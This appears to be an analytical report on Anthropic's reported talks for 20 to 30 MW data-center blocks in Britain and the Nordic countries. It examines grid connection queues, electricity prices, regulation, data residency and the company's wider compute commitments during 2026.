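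An AI company can recover most of this saving by routing requests between its sites. It can even send Europe's morning traffic to the United States, where most people are still asleep, because a delay of 100 milliseconds hardly matters for text. This weakens the case for building in Europe unless the American sites are full, as Anthropic's apparently were.

Each site needs its own backup generators and cooling equipment, but a company with many sites can tolerate more failures at each one. Crusoe reports that the power system at one of its sites, which runs on solar panels and old car batteries, was available 99.2 percent of the time. That leaves about 70 hours a year without it. Crusoe uses the grid as a backup and says its cloud service reaches 99.9 percent availability, but an inference company could also send requests to other sites when the power system is down.

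Security may be the hardest problem to solve with routing. Every site that runs Claude holds a complete copy of the weights, and anyone who stole one could run the model without Anthropic's controls. Delivering a 2-terabyte model over a fast line takes 27 minutes, and a thief would need the same time to send it out. Anthropic can encrypt the weights, and it can limit how much data leaves a building because text answers need little bandwidth, but it would have to apply and check those protections at every site. With ten sites, it would have ten buildings to inspect and perhaps ten landlords whose staff can get near the machines. In a shared data center, other tenants would also be in the building.

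Small deals also take too much work to supply most of the capacity Anthropic needs. Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027. Adding the difference in blocks of 25 MW would mean opening 180 sites in a year, and a lease for 25 MW can take almost as much negotiation as one for 250 MW. A developer with many similar sites could reduce the work by offering them under one contract. Otherwise, Anthropic could manage perhaps a dozen such deals a year, adding about 300 MW, as much as the Memphis data center it got from SpaceX in a single agreement.

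## Power, land and data rules in the UK and the Nordic countries

A company looking for 20 to 30 MW in Britain in autumn 2026 had little hope of getting it through a new grid connection, so it needed a building that already had power. The Nordic countries had colder air and, in some regions, much cheaper electricity, but the company's chances of finding capacity there depended heavily on location.

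### The queue for the British grid

A developer connecting a new data center in Britain has to accept an offer from a network company and then join a queue. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the total capacity of projects with such offers rose from 41 GW to 125 GW, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centers account for about 73 GW of the 125 GW, while Great Britain's peak demand is 45 GW. Data centers already connected total about 2 GW, according to Anthony's *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (GridteamAI, 2026).

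| Size of project | Number of projects | Capacity requested | Share of data center queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% |
| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% |

The projects in the 10 to 50 MW band average 29 MW, about the size of the deals CNBC described. They take up very little of the queue, but they can get stuck behind larger projects that need the same network upgrade.

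Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Ofgem explains that applying is cheap and that land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some developers therefore apply in several places and need to sell only one or two sites to make a profit. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects switched their requests to data centers.

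Nobody knows how much of the 73 GW represents real projects. In a survey by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British electricity system, developers of 71 data centers totaling about 20 GW reported a financial commitment and a final decision to build, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*. The survey was voluntary, and developers had an interest in making their projects look serious. But even 20 GW would be ten times the capacity connected now.

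A 25 MW project can often connect to the local distribution network instead of the high-voltage transmission grid. If the local network has room, the project may not have to wait for work on the national grid. If not, NESO has to assess the effect on the transmission system, and the project may have to wait for the same upgrades as other projects. Ofgem found no fixed size above which a project needs this assessment, because the need depends mainly on spare capacity in each place.

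A developer starting a new project in September 2026 may have been unable to join the national queue. Stephenson Harwood's *Demand connections DESNZ consultation and reforms update* reported in the spring that NESO would introduce the most important reforms before it reopened the queue to new applications. Ofgem planned to decide on its part of the reforms later in 2026, and on 20 November Anthony at GridteamAI still described the main measure as a proposal.

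### What the reforms would mean for a small site

The main measure is a "commitment fee" to discourage speculation. A developer would have to put up £237,500 to £712,500 for each megawatt it requests, usually as a bank guarantee or cash deposit. It would get the money back when the data center connects and lose it if the project fails.

The fee would apply only to projects above 40 MW, so it matters whether a tenant's "30 MW" means IT capacity or the site's total grid demand. With 30 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.3, a site needs 39 MW from the grid and would avoid the fee. At the survey average PUE of 1.52, it needs about 46 MW, and the developer would have to put up between £11 million and £32 million. Ofgem says it will consider changing the threshold if many applications arrive just below 40 MW.

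The threshold applies to the whole project, so if a company rented 25 MW on a new 200 MW campus, its landlord would have to secure the fee for all 200 MW. A data center that already has its connection would pay nothing. This gives existing data centers another modest advantage over new ones, since most developers of viable projects would eventually get their money back.

Of the 120 developers and other organizations that responded to Ofgem's earlier call for views, 76 supported a fee, but only 18 supported this version, a lump sum held until connection. More liked a deposit that shrinks as the developer makes progress, or one that grows as the project nears completion. Ofgem preferred the lump sum because it is the easiest to run and does the most to deter speculators at the start.

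Ofgem also wants developers to prove at fixed stages that they have a credible customer, have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and can pay for the project. A developer without a customer could lose its place in the grid queue. If these rules take effect, a letter from a company like Anthropic would help a developer keep its grid connection as well as borrow money. The consultation closed on 16 September, two days before CNBC's story, so British developers already had a reason to look for AI tenants and to talk up any interest they found.

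The government has also made broader promises. On 30 September it announced Great British Grid, a publicly owned body meant to speed up construction of the network (Mishra, 2026, *UK launches Great British Grid to speed-up connections*). A month later, Chancellor John Healey promised faster connections for data centers in his Budget (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). New lines and substations take years to build, so neither promise would help a tenant that wanted computers running in 2027.

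### Electricity prices and the AI Growth Zones

British electricity is expensive for industry, and the government's main relief for business users does not cover data centers. The British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme exempts eligible manufacturers that use a lot of electricity from some costs, but data centers do not qualify because they are not manufacturers.

Data centers can get an electricity discount in certain AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for large AI projects. Great Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, so a buyer in Scotland pays the same as one in London even when Scottish wind farms produce more than the lines south can carry. The government then has to deal with the cost of turning wind farms off. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed giving data centers part of the money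 saved when they use that power where it is generated.

| Location of AI Growth Zone | Maximum discount from April 2027 |
|---|---|
| Scotland | £24 per megawatt hour |
| Cumbria | £16 per megawatt hour |
| North East England | £14 per megawatt hour |

DSIT gives these rates for a 500 MW data center, which could save up to £80 million a year. At the same saving per megawatt, a site with 25 MW of IT capacity and 32.5 MW of facility power would save about £5 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of the estimated rent for an empty building of that size, but about 2 percent of the price of a compute contract. A small site might get less than the maximum, and the government plans to review the scheme in 2030.

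Scotland's first zone, around a site owned by the operator DataVita, could qualify for the full £24, according to CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*. DataVita might also have a hall to rent, whereas much of the capacity in other zones is planned but not yet built.

Projects in the zones are supposed to get priority for grid capacity that other developers give up, and the government can reserve capacity for them in advance. DSIT said its measures together would deliver power up to five years sooner. The earlier power would be worth far more to an AI company than £5 million a year, but the reserved capacity depends on the reforms that Ofgem had not yet finished.

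Critics doubt how much the zones have added so far. The government said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion, but later described this as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) takes this account from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which EuropeanPowell advised. The region's ten large data centers already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone. If that is right, the zone's main benefit for a tenant would be cheaper or faster power at sites that developers were already planning.

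### Planning permission and local resistance

A new 25 MW data center would need permission from the local council. DSIT says only a few very large projects may need the national process, which is meant to take about 18 months but often takes longer. It found that councils often lack the expertise to assess AI data centers and promised £4.5 million for a team of specialists to help them.

Carbonez (2026), in *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*, reports that the government faces mounting opposition from people who live near proposed sites. Koopman found that projects were stalled in planning at the time of the Budget.

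The government responded with HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which sets expectations for developers. They should pay the energy costs they cause, save water, offer waste heat to nearby buildings, create jobs and apprenticeships, and help with national security. New sites should have a PUE of 1.3 or lower. HM Treasury only encourages most data centers to meet these expectations, but "strategic" ones must meet them to get extra government help. Strategic data centers must also agree on a local investment plan in proportion to their size.

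HM Treasury estimates that the UK needs 6 GW of AI data centers by 2030, equal to 240 sites of 25 MW. To meet that need, the government is likely to concentrate on large campuses, and a small project would probably get little help and face few extra obligations.

Most of these constraints affect whoever builds the data center. A tenant moving into a finished hall does not have to wait for council approval or a new grid connection, which is why existing space is so valuable around London, where power is scarcest.

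Nscale's planned £2 billion data center at Loughton, in Essex just outside London, had Microsoft as its main tenant but no electricity to start operating, and it faces a delay until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Microsoft reportedly withdrew in October. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, attributes the report to the Telegraph, and Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, says the reason was the wait for power.

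Loughton had a well-known developer, financial backing and Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, as a customer, so a smaller tenant could not have solved the problem by paying more rent. If Microsoft still wants that capacity in Britain, it will now be competing with everyone else for finished data halls.

### Power and cooling in the Nordic countries

In Norway, Sweden and Denmark, the price of electricity depends on where the buyer is. The national grid operators divide these countries into areas, and the power exchange calculates a price for each one. When the lines out of an area are full, it can't export any more of its surplus power, so the price there falls. This often makes electricity cheap in northern Norway and northern Sweden, which have many hydroelectric plants and few people.

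| Country | Price areas | Main sources of electricity | What a tenant has to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Five | Almost entirely hydropower, with some wind | Statnett's freeze on new reservations until August 2027 |
| Sweden | Four | Hydropower, nuclear and wind | No tax reduction for data centers since July 2023 |
| Finland | One | Nuclear, wind and hydropower | A 2025 government decision to end data centers' lower electricity tax |
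| Denmark | Two | Mostly wind, with solar and biomass | Hardly any hydropower, so prices depend more on the weather and on neighboring countries |
| Iceland | Outside the European power market | Hydropower and geothermal | No cable for importing electricity in a dry year |

Narvik, in northern Norway, illustrates how the price areas work. When OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker announced a data center there in 2025, they said power prices were well below the European average because the region had plenty of hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker*. They were promoting the project, but their explanation is sound.

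Electricity in the area is cheap because there is a surplus, which each large data center reduces. Narvik's planned 230 MW, running all year, would use about 2 terawatt hours. New power lines to the south would let producers sell the remaining surplus for more. A six-year compute contract largely protects the AI company from higher electricity prices if the supplier pays for power, but a company with a twenty-year lease would probably have to pay them itself.

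A cold climate also lets more of a grid connection's power go to computers. At the PUE of 1.3 that HM Treasury wants from new British sites, a 32.5 MW connection can supply 25 MW of IT capacity. At 1.1, Bitdeer's target at Tydal, the same connection could supply 29.5 MW, enough for nearly a fifth more chips. Where grid capacity is the main constraint, the extra capacity is worth more than the saving on the electricity bill.

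Taxes can cancel out part of the price advantage. Data centers in Sweden used to pay a much lower electricity tax, as heavy industry does, but since July 2023 they have paid the full rate. Finland's government decided in 2025 to make a similar change. For a site that uses 285 gigawatt hours a year, each extra $10 of tax per megawatt hour adds $2.85 million a year. That would noticeably raise the cost of a lease but would rarely decide a contract in which chips make up most of the price.

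Nordic governments have been less welcoming to crypto mines than to AI. In June 2025, Norway's government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers for the most power-intensive mining. In Iceland, the state power company turned away new miners in December 2021 because electricity was short. Owners of existing mines therefore have good reason to convert them to AI, since their grid connections are scarce and mining is unpopular.

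Neighbors complain about bitcoin mines too, especially the fan noise, but they may not like the consequences when one closes. Residents of Hadsel, in northern Norway, campaigned for years against a mine there. When it shut in 2024, the local grid company lost its largest customer and charged everyone else more. In Tydal, by contrast, Bitdeer's subsidiary is building 15 houses in the municipality and expects about 100 jobs at the site, up from 50, Digi.no reports. Tydal has only 770 residents, so the jobs probably help explain why the conversion has gone ahead with little trouble.

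Norway froze new reservations in November, two months after CNBC's report, so the freeze cannot be why Anthropic was looking at small sites. It does make landlords' existing connections more valuable, and a tenant that waited until the end of the year would have had fewer choices and less bargaining power.

### Who could supply 20 to 30 MW

Three kinds of company could realistically have offered a block of this size. No source links any of the examples below to Anthropic's talks.

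Established operators rent out halls in existing data centers. They are the most obvious choice in Britain because they already have grid connections, but many of their halls would need new cooling for AI chips. Their other customers also tend to want space near London, where a 25 MW block would be hard to find.

Owners of bitcoin mines have large grid connections and, especially in Norway, cheap power. Bitdeer is keeping 47 MW for itself at Tydal, split between two halls. At a PUE of 1.1, each hall would have about 21 MW of IT capacity, just inside the 20–30 MW range that CNBC reported. A customer there would contract for compute with Bitdeer's AI cloud business and would have to wait until the second half of 2027.

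Neoclouds also provide the chips, often in someone else's building. In Narvik, Nscale and Aker planned to start with 20 MW, for an initial investment of about $1 billion, according to Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*. That is about $50 million per megawatt. Ofgem puts the average cost of a data center at £9.5 million per megawatt, so the $1 billion almost certainly includes chips. Crusoe, another neocloud, has a 12 MW facility in Norway, with a planned expansion to 52 MW.

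Given these examples, a company could plausibly find 20 to 30 MW in Norway, either as a single block or as the first phase of a larger site. In Britain, 47 projects of 10 to 50 MW were waiting in the queue, but these would not help a company that needs computers soon. It would have to find an operator with a spare hall.

### What happened to OpenAI's projects

OpenAI announced large projects in both regions in 2025 and had stepped back from both by mid-April 2026. In September 2025 it said it would work with Nvidia and Nscale to install 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England, and possibly 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If each chip needs as much power as those Nscale planned for Texas, the first phase would have used about 14 to 18 MW, slightly less than the deals CNBC described, and the whole project about 55 to 70 MW.

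When OpenAI paused the project on 9 April, it said it would proceed once conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. The Next Web links the regulatory complaint to copyright rules for AI. These rules should matter less to a company that only wants to run a finished model in Britain, because the dispute is about training data.

Electricity prices are high, but electricity is a small part of the cost of a site full of AI chips. OpenAI also had other reasons to cut back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) notes that the company was reducing its spending plans before going public, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainty may have driven the decision.

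It is also unclear how advanced the British project was. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited one of the key sites before announcing it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation found that the planned site of a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Because OpenAI may never have had a ready British site, the pause is poor evidence that such a site would be too expensive to run.

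The Norwegian project, which went better, is a 230 MW site at Narvik with room for another 290 MW and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI was going to take about half of the capacity but never concluded an agreement with Nscale.

Microsoft took the space instead. On 15 April Nscale said Microsoft would rent 30,000 more Nvidia Vera Rubin chips at Narvik, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine reports that OpenAI will use the Norwegian capacity through Microsoft because this costs less.

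Microsoft's choices are better evidence of how the two countries differ than OpenAI's. Within a year, Microsoft expanded at an Nscale site in Narvik, Norway, and reportedly left another in Loughton, Essex. Since the supplier was the same, the most likely explanation is that electricity was available in Narvik but not in Loughton. Narvik also suggests that larger competitors will quickly take any good Nordic capacity that becomes available, which is a problem for a company like Anthropic.

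### Does European customers' data require local computers?

European data protection law does not generally require companies to keep personal data in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can send it elsewhere if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately, or if they use safeguards such as standard contract terms approved by the Commission. The UK has very similar rules. Anthropic can therefore serve many European customers from the United States if it meets these conditions.

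The Nordic countries suit data that must stay in Europe. Sweden, Finland and Denmark belong to the EU. Norway and Iceland do not, but both apply the GDPR as members of the European Economic Area, so moving personal data from Germany to Norway does not count as sending it outside the area. The UK is outside the area, but the European Commission has accepted its data protections as adequate.

Customers often set stricter rules on data location than the law requires. A bank, hospital or government department may insist in its contract that a supplier process all of the customer's data in Europe, or in one country. Whether Anthropic wins such a contract can depend on having a local data center.

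Anthropic already sells a guarantee of this kind for the United States. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it let developers pay 10 percent more to have their requests processed only there. Otherwise a request could run wherever Anthropic had capacity. Anthropic offered no equivalent for Europe at launch. To offer one, it would need European computers under its own control. If customers paid a similar premium, it would cover some of the extra cost of a small site.

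Amazon and Google already let businesses run Claude in their European data centers, so Anthropic does not need extra sites just to reach European customers with strict data rules. A few extra sites would, however, let it sell the service directly and keep more of the revenue.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*, warns companies that resell or install Claude not to treat the Tydal site in Norway as proof that customers' data will stay in Europe. The article advises them to find out where requests actually run and what happens to those requests when a site fails.

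Suppose a customer in Paris sends Claude a confidential document. Anthropic's system might process it at Tydal but store the conversation in Virginia. If Tydal were at capacity or offline, the system might send the request to the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco opened the file to investigate a fault, that would also count as a data transfer under European rules, even if the file never left the Norwegian server. To keep the document in Europe, Anthropic would have to control storage, backups and staff access as well as the location of the chips.

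The ability to send requests anywhere also makes small sites practical. If Anthropic promised to keep certain requests in Europe, it could no longer use its American data centers for those requests when demand was high or a European site failed. It would need at least two European sites, each with room to take over some of the other's work. A few blocks of 20 to 30 MW in different countries would suit that better than a single campus of the same total size. This is a plausible reason for the talks, but Anthropic has not said that it is planning such a service.

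Even under strict controls, American authorities could use a warrant to demand the data. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, covers data that a US company controls, wherever the company stores it. A customer worried mainly about the US government would gain little from using an American company's servers in Norway, and might prefer a European supplier.

Britain has the strongest case for local computers. HM Treasury argues that the health service and the armed forces cannot rely entirely on overseas infrastructure, partly because foreign capacity could become hard to get in a shortage. DSIT accepts that some AI work can run abroad in cooperation with allies. A Norwegian site might therefore be acceptable for much of the British government's work, but the most sensitive contracts would need a site in the UK, where sites are scarce and more expensive.

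## What followed, September to December 2026

News searches for the eleven weeks from CNBC's report to 5 December 2026 found no UK or Nordic deal of 20 to 30 MW that Anthropic had signed, announced or dropped. The searches covered the UK, Norway and the Nordic countries as a group, so they could have missed a deal reported only in the Swedish, Finnish, Danish or Icelandic press. The press has linked one Nordic contract to Anthropic, for computing at Tydal, but it is too early to have resulted from the September talks because Digi.no reported the lease behind it on 4 August.

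### Why a small deal could go unnoticed

Anthropic often leaves others to reveal its deals. It did not confirm its first contract with Nscale when the news came out, and The Information revealed the more than a dozen preliminary US leases that London Mercury described in June. Bitdeer published the terms of the Tydal lease because it answers to the US securities regulator and the contract was very large for a company of its size. A privately owned landlord with one spare hall would not have to publish its terms, and its contract might forbid it to name the tenant.

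Anthropic's securities filings would not show a deal this small. Its total commitments rose from about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November to $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, according to Cape Fear Advisors and EconoTimes. If both totals count the same things, Anthropic added $5.5 billion in eight days. That is enough for one or two compute contracts of 20 to 30 MW at the prices it pays elsewhere, but nothing suggests that it signed any.

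Eleven weeks is also a short time to negotiate a lease, though the lack of news is still some evidence against a deal. Someone who thought in September that Anthropic had a one in two chance of signing by December, and that the press would report half of such deals, should lower that estimate to one in three after hearing nothing.

### The Australian lease

Two days before CNBC's report, Reuters reported that Anthropic had signed its first data center lease in Australia. The landlord, Singaporean developer Zerra DC, plans a 2.16 GW campus on farmland about 250 kilometers west of Brisbane, according to Wallstreetcn. The campus, which iTnews calls Western Downs Digital Park, is to open in phases from 2027.

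Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, compared with CNBC's four for the European talks, but David Crisafulli, the premier of Queensland, then confirmed the story. He said Anthropic would set up in the park, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). The lease still needed approval from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board.

This is the closest comparison outside Europe because Anthropic started in much the same way in both places, advertising for a lease negotiator in Sydney as well as in London. By early July it had sent out a confidential request for bids for at least 1.4 GW in Australia, with at least 1 GW to be in use by the end of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟在澳大利亚布局1.4GW数据中心算力* (2026), which relays the Australian Financial Review. News of the lease followed about ten weeks later. Anthropic can therefore move quickly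 abroad, though it may have been talking to Zerra long before July, and a project this large is much harder to keep secret than a 25 MW hall.

The infrastructure for the 1.4 GW was to cost up to $15 billion, or $10.7 million per megawatt. That is close to Ofgem's average for a data center and about a fifth of what Nscale and Aker planned to spend per megawatt at Narvik, so the figure almost certainly excludes chips. Anthropic would have to obtain those separately, as it would under a lease in Britain or Norway.

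Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* describes a lease "for a planned 2.16GW facility", which leaves it unclear whether Anthropic has leased all of the campus or only part. If Anthropic got the 1.4 GW it asked for, it would have about two-thirds of the campus. Even a tenth would be 216 MW, at least seven times as much as one of the European deals.

Reuters' sources also said the site would be used mainly for inference, so Anthropic is willing to run a great deal of inference in one place when a developer can supply the land and power. Zerra is to arrange the renewable electricity and pay for the grid connection. In Britain, a developer offering the same thing would have to wait in the queue for a grid connection. That wait explains small European deals better than the type of work does.

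### More capacity from Nscale and SpaceX

In October Anthropic was negotiating a second contract with Nscale, again worth $45 billion. *Nscale er i dialog om ny milliardavtale med KI-gigant* (Røise, 2026) reported the talks to readers in Norway, where Nscale's most powerful backer, Kjell Inge Røkke, is a well-known investor. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also covered them in *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

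The price matches that of the first contract, which covers 460 MW, so the talks were probably about another building of the same size at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Anthropic apparently had not signed by early November, since the most it could owe Nscale under the contracts in its filing was about $44.6 billion, roughly the price of the first building alone.

The two companies have already agreed on terms, so a second building would need much less negotiation than the first, and far less than a string of small deals.

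Anthropic also made a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, Forlini reports. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that these would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, two and a half times the fee SpaceX disclosed in May. In mid-September, Wallstreetcn reported another computing agreement, for $13.7 billion, between Anthropic and a company called Rum Group.

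### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The document is preliminary, so the company can revise it until the regulator declares it effective, and the first version left the share price blank. It is still better evidence about Anthropic's computing than most press reports, because a company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors.

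The company's minimum commitments to suppliers grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. Over the same period, its leases that had not yet started grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that some of these measures overlap, so adding them up would give the wrong total.

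By Sean's count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for at least $276.2 billion, or about 31 percent, of the $900.9 billion total. Anthropic expects a growing share of its spending to go to a program it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and houses them in dedicated buildings that other companies run. The first of these buildings opened in 2026. If the European talks were part of this program, Anthropic was probably looking to lease halls and supply the chips itself.

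These totals are grouped by supplier and contract type, not by country, so they don't show how much capacity Anthropic wants in Europe. Some of the arrangements are clearly American, such as Anthropic's guarantee of up to $500 million of a US data center company's power contract.

Forlini also reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips across its different clouds. That makes small sites more practical, because Anthropic already divides its work among several suppliers and four kinds of chip. A company with one supplier and one kind of chip would have to do a lot of engineering before it could use an extra 25 MW in Norway.

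On 2 November Anthropic added a risk factor to its prospectus about suppliers that need other companies' money or credit to buy chips and build. If they can't get it, Anthropic wrote, capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". AMD's commitment also depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms. A week before the risk factor was added, Elon Musk had written that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. Musk's company competes with the neoclouds for Anthropic's business, so he is not a neutral judge, but Nscale and Volta were both still looking for money that autumn.

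A small site is easier to finance. At Narvik's cost of $50 million per megawatt, a supplier would need about $1.25 billion for 25 MW, including chips, compared with roughly $71 billion for the whole Monarch project. If the hall is already built and the tenant brings its own chips, the operator might need to borrow only enough to refit the cooling.

### The gas generators

The Financial Times reported on 8 November that Anthropic had agreed in late September to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas company. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the story, which relies on one unnamed person. Both companies declined to comment.

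OnePWR had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but could not afford to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and installation. It was paying for OnePWR's place in Caterpillar's queue, much as a tenant in a powered site benefits from a grid connection that someone else applied for years ago.

The price works out at $2 million per megawatt:

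$3.4 billion ÷ 1,700 MW = $2 million

A site with 25 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.3 would need about $65 million of generators, not counting fuel and spare machines. That is roughly the cost of one year's rent for an empty data center of the same size. If the report is right, Anthropic will also own far more equipment than before, since the purchase is about seven times what it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

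Nobody has reported where the generators will go. The United States is the obvious guess, because the seller is in Texas and Anthropic already plans to run some of its sites on gas. Gas can also bring legal trouble, as it has for Musk's AI company xAI, which faces a lawsuit over the turbines at its Memphis site.

### How 20 to 30 MW compares with Anthropic's other projects

| Project | Capacity | One deal of 20–30 MW as a share | Deals of 25 MW needed to match it | Source |
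|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta's lease at Tydal | 121 MW | 17–25% | 5 | Bitdeer |
| First Nscale building | 460 MW | 4–7% | 18 | Kobie |
| US leases reported in June | Over 1 GW | At most 2–3% | At least 40 | London Mercury |
| Gas generators | 1.7 GW | 1–2% | 68 | Stan |
| Whole Australian campus | 2.16 GW | About 1% | 86 | Wallstreetcn |

The comparisons are rough because the Tydal figure is IT capacity, the generators' output is facility power, and it is unclear from the sources which of the two the other figures measure. The preliminary US leases could also have changed since June.

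One deal would add almost nothing to Anthropic's total capacity. Parekh's figures suggest the company will add an average of more than 12 MW a day in 2027, so 25 MW is about two days of growth.

Five deals would be more useful. Together they would provide 125 MW, slightly more than Volta is leasing at Tydal and enough for roughly 55,000 to 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At Volta's rate, the five deals would cost about $1.7 billion a year, including chips. Anthropic could spread them over several countries, so that a fault at one site would disable only a fifth of the capacity.

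Ten such deals would provide 250 MW, a little over half the capacity of the first Nscale building, but some of Anthropic's larger projects should be open by the time it had negotiated that many.

### Why capacity now may be worth more than capacity in 2028

Anthropic was already paying extra for computing it could use immediately. It told investors that the $5.0 billion of short-term computing it bought in the third quarter of 2026 "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. If the premium was 25 percent, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion that quarter.

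Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of its spending on short-term computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) connects the loss to that spending, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter, even with the expensive computing. The company's adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19 to 15 percent, is a better indication of what the short-term contracts cost it.

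A small European site could replace some of that computing. At Volta's rate, 25 MW costs about $345 million a year, so the same capacity at a 25 percent premium would cost an extra $86 million a year. Opening the site at the end of 2026 instead of the end of 2028 would save about $170 million if Anthropic would otherwise have paid the premium for the full two years. The extra staff and cooling at a small site would cost less than a tenth of that.

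The site would hardly protect Anthropic from losing SpaceX as a supplier. It would cost $345 million a year, about 1 percent of the $3.1 billion a month that the SpaceX supply costs.

By 2028 Anthropic should be much less short of computing capacity, so another 25 MW would matter less. The payments due under its longer-term commitments rise from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. Cape Fear Advisors' figures exclude leases that have not started. But if lenders refuse to fund the suppliers, some of the planned capacity will not be built, and a small site that already works could be even more valuable in 2028 than it is now.

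Demand is just as hard to predict. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors projects that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters will be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic knows it has customers for capacity it can switch on today, but it has to guess at demand for capacity that opens in 2028.

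The best argument for waiting is that chips improve. If the chips on sale in 2028 do twice as much work per watt, 25 MW will then support as much computing as 50 MW does today. Under a lease, Anthropic could install the new chips at its own expense, but under a six-year compute contract it might have to keep using the old ones until 2033.

A long contract would also leave Anthropic paying for a small site after the shortage ended, so it would want a term of two or three years. A landlord with scarce power could hold out for ten or more, as Bitdeer did. Talks like the ones CNBC described could easily fail over that difference without either side announcing anything.
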